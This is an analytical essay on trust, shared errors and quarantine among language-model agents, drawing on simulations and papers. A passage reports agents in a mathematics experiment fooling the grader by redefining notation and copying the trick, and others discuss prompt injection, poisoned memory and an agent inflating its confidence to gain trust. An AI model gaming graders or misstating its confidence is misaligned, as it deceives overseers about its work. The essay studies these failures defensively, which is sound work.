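In *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*, von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn (2019) used Olsson's equations to measure the effect of trust updating over time. They simulated networks of 50 agents for 50 steps, with 100 runs per setting. The agents occasionally received a clue about a true claim. Some could communicate and others could not, and in each case the agents either updated their trust or kept it fixed at 0.66.

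When clues were right 66 percent of the time, the communicating agents that updated their trust were ahead after about 20 steps. They responded more strongly to messages that fitted their current beliefs, so they became confident sooner, usually in the right answer. But in some runs the network split into lasting camps, and on average the communicating agents with fixed trust later overtook those that updated it.

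Von Sydow and colleagues expect isolated agents with fixed trust to do best eventually, because they keep collecting clues and can't get caught in a feedback loop. The simulations ended too early to test this prediction.

The comparison somewhat favours fixed trust. Agents with fixed trust visibly overtook those that updated trust only when clues were right 66 percent of the time, the same reliability that the fixed-trust agents assumed. When clues were right 80 or 90 percent of the time, updating trust gave a faster start and no visible later disadvantage. In earlier simulations of isolated agents, updating had made little difference, though it helped slightly when agents began with accurate background knowledge.

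The three researchers did not fully agree on how to interpret the results. An early lead is valuable when a decision is urgent, such as when the claim is that a tiger is in the forest or when an agent has milliseconds to act. For a group that will work together for months, the lasting splits matter more. The early confidence may also be excessive, and von Sydow and colleagues note that the early leaders would look less impressive under the Brier score.

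### Whether the distrust is reasonable

One objection to O'Connor and Weatherall's model is that they chose the discount by hand, while a rational agent would derive it from Bayes' rule. They reply that deriving it would require assumptions about how likely a peer is to report a result when it occurred and when it didn't, and that these assumptions would be largely arbitrary too. One can also work backwards from the discount to the assumptions that would justify it.

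With P(E) = 0.75 and m = 2, a receiver whose belief differs from a peer's by 0.25 treats the peer as 2.3 times as likely to report the result when it occurred as when it didn't. At a difference of 0.50, it treats the peer as equally likely to report the result either way. At 0.75, it treats the peer as 1.8 times as likely to report the result when it didn't occur as when it did.

The reply shows that the rule can be consistent with Bayes' rule, but the assumptions behind it are false in this model, where every agent reports real results.

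Some distrust is useful when a source really is biased. O'Connor and Weatherall cite a related model by Holman and Bruner in which one agent tests only the worse option and gets artificially good results. The other agents did better when they could give less weight to sources whose data looked improbable given their own beliefs. They judged a source by its data rather than by how much its beliefs differed from theirs, but the group could still split because agents that the biased source had already influenced found its data plausible.

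O'Connor and Weatherall instead suggest distrusting sources whose data persistently differs from most other sources' data. This may catch a biased source without splitting the group, but it would also penalise a lone witness like E.

Mild distrust can also stop a group from settling on an answer too soon. When Weatherall and O'Connor raised the distrust parameter m from 0 to about 0.71 in groups that were already divided on another question, the share of true beliefs on the new question rose slightly. At that value, agents still influence each other however far apart their beliefs are, so all groups eventually agree. Weatherall and O'Connor think slower learning gave agents more time to test the better option before abandoning it. The share of true beliefs fell when m rose further, so the benefit came from temporary disagreement.

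Removing distrust wouldn't prevent every split. In *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018), Weatherall and O'Connor show that a desire to conform can also produce lasting disagreement, and they note that different causes need different remedies. They call this a "how-possibly" result, meaning that it shows a mechanism can divide a group, but not how often it does so in practice. The same limit applies to their models of distrust.

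*Scientific Disagreements and the Diagnosticity of Evidence* presents a later model in which scientists share all their data but disagree about how strongly it supports each hypothesis. Whether they split or agree depends on the size of their studies and how close their opinions must be for them to exchange views. Sharing more data can make a split more likely, so a system that gives every agent the same logs should also check whether the agents interpret them the same way.

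### Keeping some influence

In O'Connor and Weatherall's model, groups split permanently only if agents whose beliefs differ enough have no influence on each other. When O'Connor and Weatherall tried a version in which some influence always remained, no split was permanent, but agreement took so much longer that groups could in practice remain divided.

A minimum weight helps only if it is large enough to bring the agents' beliefs together in the time available. Suppose two agents average their beliefs in each round and always give each other a weight of 1 percent. The gap between their beliefs shrinks by 2 percent per round, so it takes about 34 rounds to halve and 228 to fall to a hundredth of its original size.

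The minimum weight also has to stay constant. Hegselmann and Krause describe two agents, one of which never changes its opinion while the other listens less and less. If the listener gives its peer a weight of 1/2 in round 2, 1/3 in round 3, 1/4 in round 4 and so on, it eventually reaches the peer's opinion. If the weights are instead 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, it moves only halfway there, although it never stops listening completely. Multiplying a peer's weight by some fraction after every disagreement makes the weight shrink even faster, so the two agents could remain apart even if neither is ever quarantined.

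## Shared errors and correct minorities among AI agents

The agents in these simulations usually start with random beliefs, so their early mistakes are unrelated. Real AI agents are rarely so independent. Those that run on the same language model have the same gaps in their knowledge and tend to misread evidence in the same way. Their beliefs are close together even when they are wrong, so their trust scores are high if those scores are based on divergence.

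Using different models removes only some of this overlap. Agents built on different models may still share other things, including training data, prompts, tools, the company that runs them and the sources they consult (He and Yu, 2026, *The Honest Quorum Problem*). If five different models consult the same outdated database, they can all report the same outdated answer.

### How often models make the same mistake

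Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected from picking among the three wrong options at random. In a second set of 349 models, the figure was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent by chance. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even unrelated models would probably match more often than chance. But a divergence score is low whenever two agents give the same answer, whatever the reason.

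Errors matched more often when two models came from the same company or shared an underlying design. They also matched more often when both models were accurate, even if they had different makers and designs. Better models will make fewer mistakes, but the mistakes that remain may be harder to catch by comparing answers.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how much independent information a group of models provides. Nine models from seven companies judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. An answer counted as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 human annotators. With k models and an average error correlation of φ, the number of effective votes is:

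effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) · φ)

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were worth 2.18 independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise that number above about 2.6. The majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, and the best single model 71.8 percent. A majority vote of independent models with the same error rates would have been right about 94 percent of the time.

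Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so these error rates are higher than they would be on clear-cut questions. Even so, unanimity was weaker evidence of correctness than it might seem. All nine models gave the same answer on 319 of the 1,000 items, and that answer was wrong on 29 of them.

Forecasts are probabilities, like the beliefs that agents exchange. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with typical figures of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The comparison is only rough, because the human figures come from earlier research and some of the correlation reflects surprises that no forecaster could have predicted.

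### What mixing models achieves

An obvious remedy is to build the group from different model families. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested it with 15 open models that judged whether claims were true. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is:

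both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ · √[p₁(1 − p₁)] · √[p₂(1 − p₂)]

Suppose two models each accept 20 percent of false claims. With a correlation of 0.36 between their errors, both accept 9.8 percent of these claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2 percent. Lowering both error rates to 15 percent instead reduces it to 6.8 percent. A designer who replaces an accurate model with a less accurate one from another family could therefore end up with more shared errors.

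The measured benefit of pairing models from different families was even smaller. Gorbett and colleagues used a simple classifier to read each model's judgement from its internal activity. The error correlation was 0.26 for pairs from different families and 0.36 for pairs from the same family, but the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for different-family pairs, at 8.9 percent compared with 9.8 percent. With another type of classifier, the share was slightly higher for different-family pairs, at 8.9 percent compared with 8.4 percent.

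They also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the correct answers. A model that accepts both "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72" must be wrong about one of them. If two models accept both claims, they share an error. In the worst case, 37 percent of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and this test alone could show that at least 11 percent were false. The test misses consistent errors, such as when both models accept only the false claim.

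Many belief-comparison schemes would hide these contradictions. If an agent reports a 0.90 chance of an intruder, the scheme calculates the chance of no intruder as 0.10 instead of having the agent report it. To use the test, a designer has to ask the agent both questions separately.

A group of agents may often fail together even if the errors of every pair look independent. Suppose three agents are each wrong on half of all questions. In one group, the number of wrong agents is always odd, and in another it is always even. Any two agents in either group are both wrong on a quarter of the questions, as they would be if their errors were independent. But all three are wrong together on a quarter of the questions in the first group and never in the second. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that pairwise correlations in general don't determine how often all the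 models fail together.

Chen also measured this with 67 models from 21 providers. Every model was wrong on 5.2 percent of the mathematics problems (17 of 330), compared with the 2.3 percent predicted from their pairwise correlations. With so few problems, a few faulty answer keys would change the result noticeably. When every model is wrong, no method of weighting or choosing among their answers can produce the right one.

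### How often a lone dissenter is right

Shared errors also change what it means when one agent disagrees with the rest. Suppose two groups of five agents answer yes-or-no questions, and each agent is wrong 20 percent of the time. In the first group, the agents' errors are independent. In the second, 10 percent of the questions are traps that each agent gets wrong 90 percent of the time, and each agent is wrong about 12 percent of the time on the rest. The error correlation in the second group is 0.34, slightly below what Kohli measured.

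| Per 1,000 questions | Independent errors | Shared traps |
|---|---|---|
| All five agents wrong | 0.3 | 59 |
| Four agents against one | 416 | 360 |
| Of these, the lone agent is right | 6 | 34 |
| Share of lone agents that are right | 1.5% | 9% |

The lone agent is right six times as often in the second group, though it is still wrong in about ten cases out of eleven. A rule of distrusting lone dissenters would therefore look good in most tests. But if the group splits four to one on a trap question, the lone agent is almost certainly right, and without it the group has no source of the correct answer.

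### Errors that spread through conversation

Agents that answer separately and then read each other's answers can also converge on a mistake that few of them made at first.

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, studied this effect in nine language models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions, from gun ownership to cats and dogs. In each simulation, 50 agents ran on the same model. At every step, one agent saw a list of the others' opinions and stated which opinion it wanted to support. It had no memory of earlier steps, including its own previous opinion. The probability of choosing the first opinion closely followed this formula:

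P = ½ · [tanh(β · (m + h)) + 1]

Here m is the balance of opinion in the group, from −1 when everyone supports the second opinion to 1 when everyone supports the first, β is the strength of conformity, and h is the model's own preference. With β = 2 and h = 0.2, an agent chooses the first opinion 69 percent of the time when the group is evenly split, but only 4 percent of the time when everyone else supports the second. A group that starts out supporting the second opinion will keep supporting it for a very long time, even though every member, on its own, prefers the first.

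Such lasting reversals were possible for over 60 percent of the opinion pairs with Gemma 3 27B, about 60 percent with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and about 30 percent with GPT-5 mini. The last two are small versions of Gemini and ChatGPT, and they did little or no reasoning before answering. The agents saw no arguments, and most of the questions have no correct answer. The experiment therefore shows that a majority can override a model's preferences, but not that it can override the model's knowledge.

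In *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026), groups built on four of the eight models tested "reliably talk themselves into confident agreement on objectively false claims", whichever agents could talk to each other. A possible reason is that each agent drifts towards its model's default answer, so agents running on the same model all drift in the same direction. In *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026) found that adding a pull towards an opinion specific to the model and topic reduced the error of their predictions by up to 88 percent.

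The two experiments gave different results on what a few stubborn agents can do. De Marzo and colleagues added 35 agents with a fixed opinion to a group of 50. The group adopted that opinion and kept it after the stubborn agents were removed. They calculate that for some opinion pairs, a stubborn group less than a tenth the size of the rest would be enough. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, making 10 percent of the agents stubborn hardly moved the average opinion but often prevented agreement. Groups built on a Llama model went from always reaching consensus to never reaching it. A correct minority that refuses to give in may therefore prevent a group from agreeing on an error but fail to persuade it of the truth.

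*Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) describes a test of six remedies for conformity, in which models answered alone and then heard that several peers unanimously preferred another answer. With all six, models that resisted wrong peers better also learned less from right ones. This agrees with Anthropic's conclusion that no general level of scepticism suits both situations. But according to *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), Qu and colleagues found that peers' agreement on a wrong answer did more harm than their agreement on a right answer did good.

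For a trust scheme, it matters when agents report their beliefs. If they report before reading each other's messages, low divergence at least means they reached the same view separately. If they report afterwards, it may only mean they conformed. In either case, agents that run on the same model can share errors.

### The signalling storm in full

*Agents That Model Agents* describes a simulated mobile network in which four of five agents make the same error, and proposes a score that would identify the agent that is right. Each agent is a telecom language model with 1 billion parameters, its own role and its own set of network counters to read. The Traffic Balancer, which has to decide what to do, mistakes a storm for an idle cell, as do the Energy Saver, the Slice Guardian and the Anomaly Detector. Only the Mobility Manager correctly identifies the storm.

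The Balancer scores each peer in four steps:

1. It looks up which counters the peer can read, which is public information.
2. It interprets those counters without the peer's prior assumptions, to predict what the peer should believe.
3. It measures how far the peer's reported belief departs from this prediction, using a KL divergence that gives more weight to costly confusions. Mistaking a storm for an idle cell counts as 1.00, and mistaking normal traffic for a storm counts as 0.12.
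4. It divides the precision the peer claims for its belief by this departure.

Chergui and colleagues call the result the cognitive signal-to-noise ratio. Precision is the inverse of variance, so a peer that claims to be more certain has a higher precision. With S for the claimed precision and N for the departure, the formulas are:

score = S / (N + ε)

trust weight = 1 − exp(−η · score)

The small constant ε prevents division by zero, and η sets how quickly the weight rises with the score. The table gives averages over 80 rounds at the start of the storm. Scores are in decibels, so each additional 10 represents a tenfold increase.

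| Peer | Diagnosis | Claimed precision (S) | Departure (N) | Score (dB) | Trust weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobility Manager | Storm | 40.00 | 6.676 | +7.8 | 0.451 |
| Energy Saver | Idle | 3.18 | 2.600 | +4.0 | 0.172 |
| Slice Guardian | Idle | 3.38 | 2.720 | +3.6 | 0.159 |
| Anomaly Detector | Idle | 2.93 | 11.950 | −4.3 | 0.036 |

Chergui and colleagues compared this score with a divergence gate using the area under the curve (AUC), which here is the share of comparisons in which the right peer ranks above a wrong one. The gate ranked every wrong peer above the right one, so its AUC was 0.000, while the new score's was 1.000. The Balancer also gave its own belief a weight of only 0.17, so it didn't simply keep its own mistaken belief.

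They then varied how many levels of other agents' beliefs the Balancer modelled:

| Depth | What the Balancer considers | Correct decisions | Calibration error | Time per message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Only its own belief | 0% | 0.955 | 0.32 ms |
| 1 | Also what peers believe | 5% | 0.909 | 0.40 ms |
| 2 | Also what peers should believe | 100% | 0.676 | 1.52 ms |
| 3 | Also what peers believe about the Balancer's beliefs | 8% | 0.771 | 2.57 ms |

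At depth 1, the Balancer has no standard for judging its peers, so the mistaken majority wins. At depth 2, it makes the right decisions, but the calibration error of its probabilities is high. Chergui and colleagues say performance collapses at depth 3 because no counter can confirm or refute what a peer believes about the Balancer.

### What decided the ranking

In this scenario, the Mobility Manager, the agent that was right, ranked first because it was much more confident than its peers. The score is meant to recognise the right agent by predicting what each peer ought to believe, but the Mobility Manager's departure from that prediction was 6.7, more than twice that of two of the mistaken peers. Departure alone would have ranked it third of four, with an AUC of 0.33, while claimed precision alone would have ranked it first, with the same AUC of 1.000 as the full score.

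The Energy Saver and the Slice Guardian had small departures, probably because the counters they read did show little traffic, so "idle" was close to what the Balancer expected them to report. Predicting what a peer should believe helps identify a peer that has misread its evidence, but it is less useful when the evidence itself is misleading.

An agent that is confidently wrong or lies about its confidence could exploit this. Suppose the Energy Saver still reported an idle cell but claimed a precision of 40. Its belief would depart further from the prediction, but the departure grows only with the logarithm of the claimed precision. For a normally distributed belief about a single quantity, it would rise by at most 1.8 bits, from 2.6 to 4.4. The Energy Saver would then score about 9 and the Mobility Manager about 6, so the Balancer would trust the wrong agent most. The numbers would differ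 in the simulation, which weights errors by their cost. Chergui and colleagues anticipate inflated confidence and propose basing long-term reputation on a scoring rule that rewards honest uncertainty, but such a rule can be applied only once the outcome is known.

The reported thirteenfold advantage in trust weight also overstates the margin, because it compares the Mobility Manager with the Anomaly Detector, the lowest-ranked peer. The Mobility Manager's weight is only 2.6 times the Energy Saver's and 2.8 times the Slice Guardian's. The three mistaken peers and the Balancer have a combined weight of 0.54, more than the Mobility Manager's 0.45, so the correct diagnosis can't have prevailed on weight alone. It probably prevailed because the mistaken agents were less certain.

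The experiment also tests only disagreements in which the confident dissenter is right, because its designers withheld storm training from four agents. To find out whether the score identifies reliable agents or only confident ones, they would also need cases in which the majority is right and a lone agent is confidently wrong. Judging by the five-agent example above, such cases are probably more common.

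### Errors copied from a neighbour

*6G Reasoning Agent Societies* (Chergui, Fernández-Martínez and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up paper, analyses another weakness of checking each agent against its own evidence. Two agents rate the same cell on a scale from 0 to 100. One has no data on user traffic but confidently rates the cell at 70. The other has traffic data that support a rating of about 35, but it reports 52 after reading the first agent's message.

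A check of the first agent catches the unsupported 70. The second agent's 52 passes because that agent has counters for user traffic and the number is plausible. The check can't detect that the neighbour's mistake moved the second agent's number about halfway from 35 to 70.

The follow-up proves that the combined departure of a group's messages from what the agents' own evidence supports is always:

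joint departure = sum of the individual departures + dependence between the messages

The last term measures how strongly the messages vary together. Checking agents one at a time can't detect any of this dependence, even with more accurate predictions of each agent's belief, because the dependence is a property of the messages as a group.

Chergui and colleagues measured how much of the joint departure individual checks miss by running five agents on the model Mistral 7B in three arrangements. The checks missed 10 percent when the agents couldn't communicate, because all five read one common counter. They missed 13 percent when the agents formed a chain, and 23 percent when every agent read every other agent's messages. In the last case, 13 of the 23 percentage points came from the agents' influence on each other. Communication also made the agents look more reliable, and in this arrangement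 the group's overall trust score was 30 percent too high.

An agent that learns something true from a neighbour creates the same kind of dependence as one that picks up an error, so the 23 percent is not an error rate. It may also be an imperfect estimate for other systems, since the researchers used Mistral 7B both to run the agents and to predict what the agents should report. They note that this makes the individual departures look smaller than an independent check would. If a model misreads a counter, a second copy will probably predict the same misreading, so comparing the two won't reveal the error.

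### When honest agents approve a mistake

Engineers of distributed systems have long used votes to tolerate faulty computers. They usually plan for Byzantine agents, which are faulty agents assumed to behave in the worst possible way, including telling different lies to different peers. If few enough agents are Byzantine and all the others apply the rules correctly, a large enough majority guarantees a sound decision.

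He and Yu argue that language models break this last assumption. In their example, several agents review a request to give a program write access to a company's live systems. Every agent receives the same evidence, follows the voting procedure and signs its vote. They approve the request, although it violates a security boundary. He and Yu call this the honest quorum problem, where "honest" means only that the agents followed the procedure.

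To prevent it, the number of approvals required, q, has to satisfy:

q > f + e

Here f is the largest number of Byzantine agents, and e is the largest number of other agents likely to approve the same bad request by mistake. The threshold can't be too high either, because some agents will fail to approve good requests.

He and Yu illustrate the trade-off with seven agents, one of which may be Byzantine. Suppose the agents are copies of one model, and that up to five of the other six may wrongly approve the same bad request and up to two may fail to support a good one. With the Byzantine agent's vote, a bad request could get six approvals, so blocking it takes a threshold of seven. But a good request is guaranteed only four approvals, so no threshold works. If a group of different models lowers the five to two and the two to one, a threshold of five works. The numbers are invented, so they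 don't measure how much mixing models helps.

Adding more copies of one model doesn't reduce the risk of an error they all share. If there is a 3 percent chance that all copies of a model will misread a bad request and approve it, and the copies can meet the approval threshold by themselves, the group will approve the request at least 3 percent of the time, whether there are ten copies or a thousand.

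He and Yu also prove that no rule can guarantee correct decisions if it is based only on which agents cast which votes. The same votes could come from agents that are right or from agents that are all wrong, just as the same five beliefs about the server could come from a faulty E or an informed one. A rule that compares probabilities uses more detailed reports but has the same limit, so it needs something besides the reports, such as a trusted verifier, independent evidence or a tested limit on how many agents make the same mistake.

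### A correct minority in a group of 100

A minority that is right and speaks up may still fail to change the outcome. *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on 71 mathematics problems. Their instructions forbade cheating. They could post on a public board, message each other privately and read every accepted solution in a shared library.

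After about an hour, the group had correctly solved 37 problems. One agent then found a way to fool the automatic grader by redefining mathematical notation. Its accepted solutions appeared in the library, where other agents found the trick, and within 27 minutes the grader had accepted the group's solutions to the remaining 34 problems.

| Group | Share of agents | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9% | Used the trick |
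| Converts | 5% | Hesitated, then used it |
| Objectors | 24% | Refused to use it and protested or reported it |
| Unaware | 62% | Didn't notice it before the problems ran out |

Some agents saw that the grader accepted the false proofs and concluded that the warning against cheating was a bluff. Others gave up on honest work because cheating peers kept finishing the problems first. The objectors outnumbered the agents that cheated, but they had no way to dispute a solution, remove it from the library or penalise the agent that submitted it.

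Comparing beliefs would probably not have helped the objectors. Agents that hadn't noticed the trick had little reason to doubt solutions the grader had accepted, so most of the group would have disagreed with an objector who believed the solutions were worthless. A reputation based on accepted solutions would also have favoured the exploiters. But the objectors' claim was easy to check, because the false proofs were in the shared library. They reported the trick to the organisers, but nobody was monitoring the feedback channel while the experiment ran.

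## Isolating an agent and letting it back in

The agents that objected to cheating in the Google DeepMind experiment had no way to stop it. Being able to quarantine other agents would have helped them, but the cheaters could also have used that power against the objectors. Designers can choose how to quarantine an agent separately from how to score it, so A's score of 0.47 for E could lead to anything from ignoring one of E's reports to shutting E down.

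### What an isolated agent can still do

| Grade of quarantine | What the agent loses | What it can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring its reports | Influence on the peer that ignores it | Persuade other peers, write to shared memory, act |
| Blocking its writes | The ability to change shared memory | Read memory, send messages, act |
| Removing its links | All contact with its peers | Act with any tools it still has |
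| Suspending its actions | The use of its tools | Send messages and evidence |

The right grade of isolation depends on what the designer fears. If E might take a working server offline by mistake, suspending its actions prevents that and still lets E send A the log. Removing E's links instead would hide the log from everyone else and, if an attacker controls E, would leave the attacker with E's tools.

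Some systems for language-model agents already use these grades. *SuperLocalMemory* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a shared memory that stops agents with a trust score below 0.3 from writing or deleting. It also records which agent created each memory, because blocking an agent doesn't remove what it has already written. *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) puts a gate between agents and their tools. The gate controls actions rather than messages, so an agent that has lost the authority to act could still tell its peers what it knows.

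*ARC-2* (Eide and Holt, 2026) separates withdrawing a robot's authority from physically stopping it. A robot that is lifting a patient, for example, shouldn't simply freeze when it loses its authority.

### Who decides

With a threshold score of 0.5, A and C would quarantine E, while B and D would not. If each peer decides for itself, B and D can still pass on what E has found. If the four vote, they tie. A supervisor that compares E with the group's median belief of 0.15 would give it a score of 0.54 and not quarantine it. If a single accusation were enough, A could get E removed, and E could get A and C removed.

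Voting reduces errors only if the judges make different ones. Suppose each of five judges recognises a faulty agent 90 percent of the time and wrongly flags a sound agent 5 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority vote catches 99 percent of faulty agents and flags about 0.1 percent of sound ones.

Whoever decides to isolate an agent, something outside that agent has to enforce the decision. Johnson (2026) points out in *Deliberative Curation* that many agents keep no memory between interactions, so a sanctioned agent may have no record of the sanction. *The Controllability Trap* (2026), a proposal for governing military AI agents, requires restrictions to apply directly to an agent's tools, because an agent could reason its way around an instruction.

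### How many sound agents a threshold catches

Suppose 2 out of 100 agents are faulty, and a test flags 90 percent of faulty agents and 5 percent of sound ones. On average, one round flags 1.8 faulty agents and 4.9 sound ones. Nearly three-quarters of the flagged agents are sound because sound agents outnumber faulty ones 49 to 1.

False alarms also accumulate over repeated rounds. A sound agent avoids a false alarm with probability 0.95 in one round and 0.95²⁰, or 0.36, over 20 independent rounds. The test therefore flags 64 percent of sound agents, about 63 of the 98, at least once. If quarantine is permanent, the group loses most of its members to remove two unsound agents.

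Requiring a larger divergence before quarantining an agent reduces false alarms but misses more faults. In the table, divergence scores are assumed to follow two bell curves, one for sound agents and one for faulty agents. The curves have equal width and are spaced to match the test above.

| False-alarm rate | Detection rate | Faulty agents flagged per round | Sound agents flagged per round | Sound agents flagged at least once in 20 rounds |
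|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 98% | 2.0 | 19.6 | 99% |
| 5% | 90% | 1.8 | 4.9 | 64% |
| 1% | 73% | 1.5 | 1.0 | 18% |
| 0.1% | 43% | 0.9 | 0.1 | 2% |

If faults persist, a strict threshold is less of a drawback than it appears from the table. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, the test misses a faulty agent in more than half of all rounds, but it has a 94 percent chance of catching a constantly faulty agent within five rounds. The designer has to consider how much harm the agent could do during that delay.

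The 64 percent figure is based on the assumption that false alarms are random. If the same five agents are always the ones falsely flagged, for example because they have information nobody else has, then only those five are flagged in all 20 rounds.

Wrongly excluding sound agents can become the main source of error. *Multi-Agent Resilient Consensus under Intermittent Faulty and Malicious Transmissions* (2024) simulates 10 sound agents and 15 malicious ones. When the malicious agents attacked in 80 percent of their messages, their peers identified them quickly, and most of the remaining error came from sound agents misclassified as malicious.

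More observations help an agent judge its neighbours if those observations are right on average. *Characterizing Trust and Resilience in Distributed Consensus for Cyberphysical Systems* (Yemini, Nedić and colleagues, 2021) studies agents that receive repeated, noisy signals about whether each neighbour is trustworthy. It proves that, under certain conditions, the agents classify all their neighbours correctly after a finite time, and can agree on a value even if malicious agents account for more than half of the network's connections. Early signals may be wrong, so in *The Role of Confidence for Trust-based Resilient Consensus* (2024) each agent keeps giving some weight to its own starting value until it has more evidence about its neighbours. Disagreement with a lone witness isn't right on average, because it wrongly counts against the witness every time.

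### Deleting agents from a discussion

In *GUARDIAN*, Zhou, Wang and Yang tested a supervisor that removes agents from a discussion between language models. After each round, the supervisor converts every response into a list of numbers that represents its content, and records which agents read which responses. A neural network compresses this information and tries to reconstruct it. The agent whose information is reconstructed least accurately gets the highest anomaly score, and the supervisor removes it before the next round.

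In one example, four agents had to work out how many red marbles were in a bag. GUARDIAN deleted an agent under an attacker's control after the first round and one that had made an honest mistake after the second. The remaining two agreed on the right answer. On a set of math problems where agents could spread each other's mistakes, groups of GPT-3.5 agents answered 56.2 percent correctly with GUARDIAN, compared with 40.8 percent with the best competing method and 34.6 percent in an ordinary debate. With GPT-4o, GUARDIAN led the best competing method by only about 2 points.

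Between 8 and 31 percent of the agents that GUARDIAN deleted were correct, depending on the questions and the type of error. Zhou, Wang and Yang say these mistakes did little harm because other agents could usually make up for the loss, but a group can't do that if it deletes the only agent that has read a relevant log.

These groups also contained many faulty agents. In one test, the attacker controlled one agent in four. At that rate, only 14 percent of the agents that the 90-percent test above flags would be sound, compared with 73 percent when 2 agents in 100 are faulty. GUARDIAN's error rate could therefore be much higher in a large group with few faults. Its accuracy on the mathematics problems also fell from 56.2 percent with four agents to 45.5 percent with seven. A simpler version that used only the current round reached 53.2 percent with seven.

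Deleting an agent also removes its useful contributions. *PropGuard* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead traces harmful content to its source, such as a poisoned memory or a manipulated tool result, then cleans up the source and has the affected agents redo their later steps. In a chain of agents answering common-sense questions, attacks that planted malicious instructions succeeded 52 percent of the time without a defence, 31 percent with GUARDIAN and 16 percent with PropGuard. The repair takes extra computation and depends on finding the right source. If the system mistook E's log for planted evidence, it would remove the log and have all the agents reason without it.

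### Why isolation can become permanent

A quarantined agent may never be able to show that the quarantine was a mistake. If A stops reading E's reports, E's score doesn't change, even if E becomes more accurate.

In AGENTCAP, every agent starts with a trust score of 0.8. An anomaly, such as a request that the gate denies, multiplies the score by 0.7, while a normal outcome closes 1 percent of the gap between the score and 1. Three anomalies in a row lower the score to 0.56, then 0.39, then 0.27. The agent loses write access after the second anomaly and enters a sandbox after the third.

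Four normal outcomes would then raise the score above the sandbox threshold of 0.3, but a sandboxed agent can't produce any because the gate refuses all its requests. Each refusal counts as another anomaly, so an agent that keeps making requests lowers its score further.

Slow recovery also hurts agents outside the sandbox, because it takes 79 normal outcomes to undo one anomaly. If a sound agent set off a false alarm in 5 percent of its requests and there were no sandbox, its average score would settle at about 0.39, where one more alarm would take it below 0.3. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tried 23 settings and found that it took 1 to 10 anomalies to sandbox an agent, and that the gate never blocked the legitimate request in each trial. They didn't test the effect of false alarms over a long run.

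In SuperLocalMemory, agents start with a trust score of 1.0. A write that contradicts existing memories lowers the score by up to 0.02, and a consistent one raises it by up to 0.01. Both effects shrink as the agent's history grows. About 42 contradictory writes in a row would take an agent below 0.3, where its writes are blocked. It could then regain trust only through other signals, such as verified recalls. An agent also loses trust for correcting an old mistake, since the correction contradicts an existing memory.

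Bhardwaj tested a related formula in simulations of 200 operations per agent. Sound agents ended with an average score of about 0.95, and none fell below the threshold. An agent that added false memories throughout ended at 0.05. One that behaved well for 100 operations and then turned hostile ended at 0.25, so it could add false memories for some time before losing write access.

Eide and Holt point out that if a robot's worst reading so far limits its authority, its authority can only shrink, and sooner or later a faulty sensor will produce a terrible reading. They would set aside a single bad reading until a second one or a check of its origin confirms it. A robot that passes recertification would get a new baseline, but the tests would have to include the situations in which it had failed.

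### Ways back in

Probation gives an agent a small role in which it can produce new evidence. In Johnson's protocol for shared knowledge bases, an agent that seems broken keeps a reduced vote, and its contributions go to a low-priority review queue. Its operator can repair it and restore its full role. Reviewing its work takes effort, so the quarantine has a time limit. After that, the agent faces ordinary sanctions, which can end in a ban. The protocol treats random errors as a sign of malfunction and systematic bias as a sign of hostility, so it might mistake a consistent dissenter like E for an attacker. Johnson simulated the voting but not the sanctions.

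A second chance can also come before the penalty. Under *Toward Standardized Cross-Vendor Agent Tool Trust Management in Autonomous Networks* (2026), a software tool is monitored for 24 hours after its score drops. The downgrade is cancelled if the score recovers in that time, but if it falls further, the tool can only read data. The delay also gives an attacker those 24 hours to act before the tool is restricted.

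Letting old evidence fade brings agents back without review. Under Jøsang and Ismail's formula, an agent with one good rating and seven bad ones has a score of 0.20. If the system multiplies both counts by 0.9 every round, the score passes 0.3 after 12 rounds and the agent returns. If it is still faulty and immediately earns another bad rating, it goes back into quarantine for five rounds. It ends up active in one round out of six until someone repairs it.

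Johnson's version keeps the score at 0.20 and shrinks only the amount of evidence behind it. After 230 rounds without new evidence, a tenth of the original evidence remains, so one good outcome would raise the score to 0.60 instead of 0.27. Time alone doesn't readmit the agent, because someone still has to give it a chance to produce that outcome.

A group can also keep collecting an isolated agent's reports without using them. It could then discover a mistaken quarantine by comparing the reports with what later happened, although running the agent takes as many resources as before and the outcomes may be known only late. If the group compared the reports with its own beliefs instead, the agent could return only by agreeing. E could get back above A's threshold by reporting 0.87 instead of 0.90, without learning anything new.

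A human reviewer could settle each appeal by reading the log, but the test above flags 6.7 agents per round. With one round an hour and ten minutes per appeal, the reviews would take about 27 hours of work a day. There may also be nobody reading the appeals, as in DeepMind's experiment.

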